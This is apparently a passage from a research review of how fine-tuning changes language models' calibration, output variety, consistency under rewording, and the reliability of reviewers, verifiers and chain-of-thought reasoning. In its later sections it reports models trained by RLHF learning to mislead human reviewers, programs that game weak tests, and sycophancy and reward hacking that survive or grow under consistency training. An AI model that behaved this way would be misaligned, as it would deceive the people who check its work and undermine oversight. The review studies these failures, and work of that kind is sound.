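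Their theory says that pretraining produces this kind of calibration when miscalibration would be easy to correct. Suppose a base model gives its main answer 70% on a set of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. If there are two possible answers, its average loss is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to about 0.673. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should already have found such a simple improvement. Calibration is provably equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left. That pretraining finds every easy improvement is an assumption, but it has partial theoretical support.

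An improvement is easy only if the model can predict, before writing the first token, how its probability will be divided among the possible answers. Otherwise it can't tell how far to raise or lower the first token's probability. A model can plausibly make this prediction when asked for the capital of France, but for a long maths problem it generally can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason step by step.

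The results of more than 650 tests on four sets of questions matched this prediction. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. When base models reasoned step by step about maths, they became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the others. For example, if 60% of the samples for every problem give the right answer, the model's confidence is 60% but its accuracy is 100%.

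Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause by training small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where an adapter did this well, the underlying model was better calibrated.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because those stages don't use the prediction loss. Tuned models were mostly overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the SFT version stayed closer to the base model. This seems to conflict with Huang, Lu and Zeng's finding that SFT alone harms calibration. A possible explanation is that the theory predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data, and SFT data may differ greatly from MMLU. The theory also doesn't cover the confidence percentages that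 models generate when prompted for them.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that after reinforcement learning, a model's confidence becomes informative only once the model has settled on an approach. After on-policy distillation, confidence is useful early in the reasoning, but later, higher confidence can go with lower accuracy. A confidence threshold that is sensible at one point in an answer can therefore be misleading at another.

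### Sampling the same answer repeatedly

A model that gives one answer too much probability will give that answer too often. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Newer models vary widely on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in 11% of calls.

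In other tests, the prompt specified the probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. Jang and colleagues compared the answers with the target using the total variation distance,

½ Σ |share of answers − target share|

The distance is 0 for a perfect match. A model that always answers A here has a distance of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The average distance over five targets rose with tuning from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B.

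OLMo 2's public checkpoints for each training stage show where the change happens. The model's average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Qwen2.5's distance instead fell from 0.203 to 0.168 after further training on code without instructions.

Base models also sample poorly. All three failed both targets with five unequal options, and the tuned Llama model matched the 70/30 target better than its base model. The base models saw three solved examples while the tuned models used their chat templates, so part of the difference could come from the prompt. However, interpolating between the base and tuned weights under a single prompt gave a similar rise, which suggests that the weights are mainly responsible for the difference.

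Raising the temperature helps little. When the target was a 70/30 split, GPT-4o's score for its first choice was nearly 15 higher than for its second. Producing that split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

A model can describe a distribution it fails to sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probabilities, or for a list of 20 draws in a single reply, its average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 for single draws. The prompts in these tests stated the distribution, so describing it required little more than copying.

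Opinion surveys are a better test because the model has to estimate the answers itself. Researchers sometimes simulate a survey by giving a model descriptions of different people and asking it to answer as each one. When Jang and colleagues did this with 100 questions from American surveys, the average distance from the real results was 0.46. When they repeated some of the questions 50 times, 57% of the simulated people gave the same answer every time. Asking the model directly for the population's answers reduced the distance to 0.22. If a researcher needs separate simulated respondents, varying the option order and question wording helps somewhat, reducing the distance to 0.36.

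### How much variety is desirable

Some loss of variety is useful, because base models can be too varied. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the average uncertainty of a model's predictions while it writes with its average loss on human text, which should match in a calibrated model. As base models wrote longer texts, their uncertainty rose well above that loss, and the writing became less coherent. One unlikely token can lead to another until the text stops making sense. The problem was almost as severe in larger models on stories and encyclopedia articles.

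Instruction tuning reduces this uncertainty, which helps models write long, coherent answers. But it also makes them worse at predicting human text, and in the largest models it leaves the uncertainty too low. A developer can therefore improve the average answer while losing some of the good answers that people would write.

The effect of SFT on variety seems to depend on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can bring a model closer to the right amount of variety whether it starts with too much or too little. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In one test after all stages of post-training, for 40% to 79% of questions, all the answers had the same meaning. That may be fine for factual questions but not for stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*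 also cites research that traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Preference data has a more general typicality bias, because raters tend to favour familiar-sounding text even when the competing answers are equally correct. If this bias adds a · log p₀(y) to the reward for an answer y, where p₀(y) is the answer's probability before training, then KL-penalised training has the same optimum as power sampling. That optimum raises each answer's old probability to the power 1 + a/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

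Suppose three equally good stories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α equals β. Training squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The least typical story almost disappears, even though it is as good as the others. Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this, since it only measures the same preference for typical text more precisely.

Verbalized sampling works around the problem without training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee, and a program then draws one at random. A typical reply to that request is a list of different jokes, so the model's preference for typical replies does less harm. On the survey questions, the method did about as well as Jang and colleagues' own request for a distribution, with a distance of 0.23.

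When Jang and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a list of 20 draws, the lists had the right proportions but almost the same order each time. A user who always takes the first item will therefore get nearly the same answer every time, so the program calling the model has to pick an item at random.

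## Consistency when the wording or the difficulty changes

A fine-tuned model may give the same answer each time a user repeats a question but a different answer when the user rewords it. Test accuracy doesn't measure either kind of consistency. For example, two models can both score 90% on a test when one has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each attempt, and the other is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

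| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| Right eight times running | 43% | 90% |
| Wrong eight times running | almost never | 10% |
| Right in most of nine attempts | 99.9% | 90% |

Model B is perfectly consistent, but it repeats the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions. Model A is better for a user who can make nine attempts, because it rarely repeats a mistake.

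A single test run can hide such differences. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports on twelve models that were each run three times as tools for automating medical assessment. Several made no mistakes whenever they completed the task but failed outright on at least one run. Agreement between models doesn't prove an answer right either, since models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026).

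### Difficulty and unanswered questions

People can work around a model's mistakes if they know where to expect them, for example only on hard questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether fine-tuning makes errors predictable in this way. They ran 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023 on five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and transformations such as shortening the talks in a conference timetable. They wrote the prompt for each kind of task in 15 ways and estimated from a survey how hard people would find each question. They sorted the replies into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant replies included refusals and any text that didn't answer the question.

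Tuned models gave more right answers than base models, but also more wrong ones, because they left fewer questions unanswered. GPT-4 left almost none unanswered. As questions got harder, the share left unanswered rarely increased as much as the share answered wrongly. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions of low and medium difficulty, but still failed some easy anagrams and geography questions. In general, there was no range of easy tasks where users could rely on the answers.

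Base models mostly avoided questions by writing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so much of the avoidance that tuning removed wasn't caution. Those failures were at least obvious. Tuned models tended to give plausible wrong answers instead, and people often accept those (see the section on checking).

These results cover models from 2023 and earlier, none of them reasoning models. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid reported informally testing the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. He found that it did much better on the problems that GPT-4 had failed.

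Some newer models also leave many questions unanswered. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave several models short factual questions from the SimpleQA test. GPT-4.1 attempted nearly 90% of them and got 50% of all the questions wrong. GPT-4o left 54% unattempted and got 26% wrong. Llama 3 8B left 57% unattempted, and 9% of the answers it gave were right. Llama 3.1 8B left 95% unattempted, and 21% of its answers were right, so it was more selective but of little use as a source of facts. How often a tuned model declines to answer therefore seems to depend on how its developer trained it. Even the best of the 13 models in the study still got about 5% of GSM8K's fairly easy school maths problems wrong.

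### Rewording the question

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They gave all the versions to 34 models, keeping the answer options in the same order. On average, the models gave at least two different answers across versions of the same question for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the test.

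Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did worse, though the models' ranking barely changed. The models may have seen the original wording in training. Scores tended to drop for more models on older tests, which fits this explanation, but the correlation was weak and the study compared only six tests.

Some of the most consistent models were among the least accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was −0.51 for models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 for larger models. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat one answer regardless of the question, and their accuracy figures support this. Four of the weakest models, including two BLOOM models and Falcon 7B, had identical scores on all six tests, each close to 25%. Always choosing the same option would produce this pattern.

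Multiple choice limits how much an answer can vary, so Faghih and colleagues let models write their answers freely. They had the models always choose the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness between attempts. Besides ordinary accuracy, they report strict accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers every wording correctly, and best-case accuracy, which counts it if the model answers at least one wording correctly. Best-case accuracy resembles pass@k, with different wordings in place of repeated samples.

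GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on GSM8K's original wording and 89.7% on average over the paraphrases. Its results differed between wordings for 15% of the problems, so it can't have solved more than 85% of them under every wording. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original questions and when the majority result over all wordings counted. But the original result (right, wrong or not attempted) differed from the majority result for 23% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling out losses on others.

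Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On GSM8K, the share of problems with mixed results fell from 48% for the 0.6B model to 16% for the 32B model. Letting the models reason at length also improved accuracy and consistency, but considerable inconsistency remained.

Some of this instability may come from the paraphrases. Two automatic checks screened them, and human annotators then judged that 92% to 98% of a sample had exactly the same meaning as the original. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has five, about 18% of the sets would contain at least one faulty version, which is higher than GPT-4.1's 15% rate of mixed results. However, a faulty paraphrase may not change the answer, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter screening left their conclusions unchanged.

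Having the models write their own paraphrases before answering raised the share of correct SimpleQA answers for six of seven models, but most of the models also gave many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 went from 9% correct and 40% wrong to 12% correct and 68% wrong. The paraphrases mainly led it to attempt questions it couldn't answer.

### Fine-tuning and sensitivity to wording

These studies mostly compare finished models, so they don't show what fine-tuning changed. The nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models in Zhou and colleagues' study are better evidence, because the two models in each pair had the same pretraining. Tuned models were generally less sensitive to which of the 15 phrasings was used, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty. Base GPT-3 could do some easy tasks only with carefully chosen prompts, so tuning probably adds, in part, a tendency to treat any reasonable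 wording as a request.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested the same models before and after SFT. The models judged whether passages answered a search query, and each received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its judgements ranked 100 passages. Choi tested each model with ten wordings of the instruction and defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores. Each training run used 10,000 examples and one of two instructions, neither of which was among the ten. One was short, and the other included a detailed definition of relevance.

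| Model | Sensitivity before SFT | After SFT, short instruction | After SFT, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

SFT reduced sensitivity to wording by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models, mainly by raising scores on the wordings that had worked badly. With the short training instruction, the 1.7B model's score on its worst wording rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while the score on its best wording rose only from 0.48 to 0.54. The model may have learned what the task was and no longer needed a clear instruction.

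The 8B model was already fairly steady, and neither of its changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the difference between the two training instructions was reliable. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave almost the same result as the detailed one. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar but uncertain difference, and Mistral 7B showed none. Choi can't say which feature of the instructions matters, because they differed in both length and precision.

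The scoring method can reverse the conclusion about whether SFT makes a model more sensitive. On a product-search task, SFT seemed to raise the 8B model's sensitivity from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017 when the model wrote out its answer. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two possible labels, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. Average accuracy was nearly the same under both methods, and almost every written answer was a valid label.

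These models were all already instruction-tuned, so the results concern further fine-tuning for one task. The measure compares average scores, so low sensitivity doesn't guarantee stable individual answers. Faghih and colleagues found that a model can get different items right under two wordings and still have the same average.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compared how stable beliefs are in base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They trained probes to estimate from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. For each statement P that the model treated as true, they tested inputs of the form "Given x, P", where x is another statement that the model didn't reject. The stability of P is the share of statements x for which the probe's probability of "true" stays above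 a threshold. For example, a model's belief that Oslo is in Norway could be less stable if the model also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible.

Twelve pairs of models and three subjects (city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions) gave 36 comparisons. The tuned model was more stable in 28 of them (77.8%) on statements that both models treated as true. The size of the difference varied widely. The 36 comparisons also aren't independent, because each pair appears three times and all the models come from four families.

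This measure doesn't test rewording, and it is only loosely linked to behaviour. When a simulated user challenged the tuned models' answers three times, answers based on less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of 36 settings, but the effect was clearly above zero in only 11. Dies and colleagues also note that a false belief that resists all evidence would count as very stable.

The evidence therefore suggests that fine-tuning makes models more consistent, especially those that start out sensitive to wording. It doesn't show that every fine-tuning run will do this for a capable model. Tuned models also tend to collapse to a single output, which may explain some of the consistency and would make their wrong answers more consistent too.

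### Consistency training

Developers can also train for consistency directly. For a question x and two ways of presenting it, τ₁ and τ₂, the loss is

loss = average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

Here f is the model's output or its activations, and d measures how far apart the two results are. For example, one version might be "What is the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21?" and the other might add "I think it's 14." The loss rewards the model only for treating both versions alike, and doesn't use the correct answer, 7.

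A model that gave the same reply to every question would have a consistency loss of zero. To avoid this, some methods use the model's result on the plain version of a prompt as a fixed target. In output-level training, the model answers the plain question, and SFT trains it to give that answer to the other version. In activation-level training, the developer records the model's activations on the plain prompt and trains it to produce similar ones on the shared part of the other prompt.

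Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* and found that the results depended on what the training kept consistent. On average across five models, two new activation-level methods reduced sycophancy substantially more than output-level training did. But in long conversations where the user rejected every answer, Gemma 3 27B began to write replies that sounded distressed. Output-level training nearly eliminated these replies, while all three activation-level methods made them more common.

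The consistency loss does not protect general ability, so Gautam and colleagues mixed 200 ordinary instruction examples into one of their training sets. That experiment tested whether facts about a person in the prompt could make the model adopt that person's character. Output-level training and one activation-level method both prevented this, but only the second worsened answers about harmless characters. A fall in the consistency loss therefore doesn't show that general scores or conduct have stayed the same or improved.

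Consistency training can also strengthen faults the model already has. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Training it to agree with its most common answer makes it give the wrong answer every time. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this risk in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a fault into each model, then applied one of seven consistency methods. The faults included reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews. The table shows how often each fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points for two of the methods.

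| Fault | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Change, activation-level | Change, output-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Differences in the starting models can explain why sycophancy rose in Africa and Mani's study but fell in Gautam and colleagues'. An ordinary instruction-tuned model usually answers the plain question without flattery, so training it to give the same answer to the other version reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani's models had already become sycophantic, often even in their answers to the plain questions. In a separate comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models but left it almost unchanged in instruction-tuned ones.

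Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces faults that take the same form in every context and weakens those that vary. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. But part of the effect has little to do with consistency, because training the models on one of their own answers per question, without comparing or selecting answers, also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs. This simpler training didn't increase sycophancy, so selecting and revising answers probably causes the increase seen with consistency training.

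The faults in these experiments were artificial, and natural ones may respond differently. Compliance with harmful requests also rose slightly in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113, though other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken safety training too. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model's behavior afterwards.

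## Checking the answers and the model after fine-tuning

Readers respond to style, which fine-tuning changes easily, so a reviewer who caught most of one model's errors may catch far fewer after the next round of training. The parent model's test scores may not hold for the fine-tuned model either.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time and a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are correct and the reviewer accepts 760 of them. If the reviewer catches 90% of the 200 errors, 20 get through, and 2.6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the reviewer catches only 60%, 80 errors get through and that share rises to 9.5%.

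Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate and still increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose it raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, but the remaining errors are harder to spot and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 60%. The model makes half as many mistakes, but that share rises from 2.6% to 4.5%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people caught a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In a reading task, a version of Llama 2 7B chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. Reviewers could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs, and students had ten minutes to judge each one and could write and run their own tests. The table covers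 only questions that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. With the programming figures, wrong answers would rise from 7.2% to 11.2% of those accepted by a reviewer of the 80% model above. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

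The programming reward explains much of the result. In a pilot study, the students wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This is RLVR with a weak verifier. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

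The story results are less secure. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but had almost no way to reward a correct answer.

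Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, full stories and step-by-step prompting. RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. They repeated only this set-up of the three and had no human reviewers, so they didn't measure catch rates. They also point out that the programming set-up cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

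The programming result still supports the narrower conclusion that a model trained against a few simple tests can learn to write wrong programs that pass such tests. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect on reviewers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports related evidence from another set-up. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies received the top rating, an increase of 48%, but the replies also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

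### Turning many attempts into accuracy

A verifier can make a model useful even when most of its attempts fail. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, a the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If 10% of attempts are right and the verifier accepts all of them and 5% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 10% of all attempts.

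More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts an answer, but they don't raise that 69%. With 50 attempts, the verifier will almost certainly accept at least one answer, and a user who takes the first accepted answer will be right about 69% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the user would be right 99.5% of the time. Pass@k assumes that somebody can recognise a right answer, so it overstates what a user with an imperfect verifier will get. The table shows how the share of right answers depends on the difficulty of the problem.

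| Attempts that are right | Verifier passes 5% of wrong answers | Verifier passes 0.1% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

Harder problems need a stricter verifier. A verifier that works well on routine questions can be nearly useless on questions the model almost never gets right, because nearly all the answers accepted on those questions are wrong.

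Adding another verifier helps if it misses different errors. Two independent verifiers that each pass 5% of wrong answers would together pass 0.25%, and 98% of the accepted answers in the first example would be right. If both miss the same errors, the figure stays at 69%. A similar problem arises when a tuned model gives the same false answer in most of its attempts, because a verifier that misses the error once may miss it every time.

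### What each kind of verifier establishes

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program gives the expected output for the tested inputs | All other inputs, and mistakes in the expected outputs |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the claim in words |
| Source check | The cited document exists and supports the claim | Whether the document is correct, and what the answer leaves out |
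| Second model | Another model accepted the answer | Errors that both models make |
| Self-check | The model still favours its answer | Whether the answer is right |

A test suite's value depends on which inputs it covers. If a faulty program fails on 20% of inputs, three random tests miss the fault 51% of the time and twenty miss it about 1% of the time. If the program fails only on an empty list, even a thousand random tests may miss the fault. A developer should also keep some tests out of training, because RLVR pushes the model towards whatever passes the tests it trains on.

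Source checks work only if somebody opens the source. The health article *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, reposted by beSpacific (2026), describes chatbot answers whose footnotes led nowhere. Professionals can also miss errors in fluent text. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) reports that *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on reality, contained several invented or misattributed quotations. Looking up each quotation would have exposed them. Axios also cites research that found service workers didn't check AI-generated text mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

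A second model costs little to run and can check far more text than a person can, but it may have learned from similar data and share the first model's biases. It helps to measure what share of the first model's errors it catches, since the second model's overall accuracy doesn't predict which errors it will miss.

A model's checks of its own answers are even less reliable, partly because tuned models rate an answer more highly when it is presented as their own. Challenging the model in conversation doesn't reliably help. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to validate a model's business advice. The harder they challenged it, the more strongly its replies supported its original answer, even when that answer was wrong. Other models change correct answers when a user asks "Are you sure?", so whether a model keeps or changes its answer is not good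 evidence of whether the original was correct.

### A proof that doesn't depend on trusting the model

Proof checkers come closest to letting people trust an answer without trusting the model that produced it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this conjecture, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs a running time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. OpenAI published a manuscript and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics.

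In Lean, a proof is code that spells out every inference. A small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Any gap makes the check fail, however fluent the wording. Readers have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to examine and has been tested on many other proofs, but they don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or know how it found the argument. Scientific American wrote of another AI proof, on the equations of fluid flow, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

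Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out that a person still has to compare the formal statement with the claim in words. A flawless proof can establish something slightly different from the headline claim. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean theorem is weaker than the result the company announced. Anthropic's paper states that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one.

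That comparison is much less work than checking the proof, because the reader needs to examine only the final theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra axioms, and can skip the thousands of steps in the proof. Few other tasks can be split this cleanly between a reader and a program. A medical recommendation or a legal opinion, for example, has no formal statement for a program to check.

### Whether written reasoning is evidence

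No proof checker exists for most answers, so the reader has only the model's written reasoning. The reader can check the steps as an argument, and the steps may also record how the model reached its answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how reasoning affects people who can't solve the problem themselves. They showed high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult Indian engineering entrance exam questions. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

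| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people without informing them and that only the arguments for and against really help. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and overall accuracy was 60%, the same as with arguments on both sides. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the fall from 53% to 47% could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that none of these explanations made the participants good reviewers, since guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Palod and colleagues also cite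 an earlier study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

A model's written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced tests that change the reasoning and record whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer without the last three quarters of its reasoning, those steps probably didn't determine the answer.

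Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran such tests before and after SFT. They cut the reasoning short, replaced steps with dots, or paraphrased them. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on medical or common-sense questions generally made its answers depend less on the reasoning. For GPT-4 this dependence barely changed, but it was already low on most of the tests.

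One published example is a question about a patient with a painful eye. Before fine-tuning, Llama described a photograph it had not been shown, and its reasoning led to herpes simplex, but it chose herpes zoster. After fine-tuning, it repeated almost the same sentence about pain and blurry vision at every step. The medical and common-sense training data contained answers without any reasoning, so the model was trained to answer directly. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of training on worked solutions.

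For RLVR, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used two measures. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token k and compared the probability the model then gives its answer, pₖ, with the probability after all T tokens:

CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. If the model already gives its answer a 90% probability before the first step and that probability doesn't change, CIR is zero. The sufficiency test deletes the answer from the reasoning and has GPT-4o mini infer it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

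RLVR made Qwen2.5 3B more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the values are low partly because the model can do those tasks without writing anything down. When SFT on 64 worked explanations preceded RLVR, sufficiency on eight such tasks rose from under 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

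Other studies of RL disagree about the direction of the change:

- Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted plausible but flawed reasoning into the output of 12 open reasoning models and judged 49.7% of outputs unfaithful. Adding RL after SFT could lower faithfulness without lowering accuracy. Their definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it openly corrects the planted error and returns to its original answer, although most failures were mismatches between the reasoning and the answer.
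- *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared 16 finished models and found the opposite pattern. On five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of the steps of OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary for its answer, while most general-purpose models hardly depended on theirs. The models differ in much besides RL, so this is weaker evidence about training than a comparison before and after.
- *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone increased unsupported steps in reasoning that ended correctly.
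- *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RLVR can make reasoning more useful to a monitor, depending on the training data, but not because the answer depends more on the reasoning.

These measures need careful interpretation. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model for depending on its reasoning and got no measurable improvement. The model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever the passage contained. Results also varied more between repeated runs than between different rewards, so a single training run is weak evidence for any of these effects.

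Developers can probably train for faithful reasoning, though doing so used to reduce accuracy. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an accuracy loss of about 20% on TruthfulQA. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a separate training stage that strengthens the statistical link between reasoning and output. This stage restored most or all of the lost link in three models whose reasoning had become less informative.

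Written reasoning is therefore useful mainly as an argument that a reader can check. If a solution adds three subtotals, anyone can redo the sum and see whether it is correct, however the model found it. The reasoning is much weaker evidence of why the model chose its answer, and its presence alone is no reason to accept that answer.

### Which test results carry over

Fine-tuning doesn't change the parent model's pretraining text or its cutoff date, and it usually leaves the tokenizer and architecture the same. After light fine-tuning, the parent's scores on broad knowledge tests are a reasonable first estimate of the new model's scores, but these can hold steady while the model's behavior gets much worse, as in the insecure-code experiments.

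Lobo and colleagues list other known side effects of fine-tuning, including lost skills, weaker safety filters, stronger bias and a higher risk that the model reveals its training data. Together with the results in earlier sections, this suggests rerunning at least the following:

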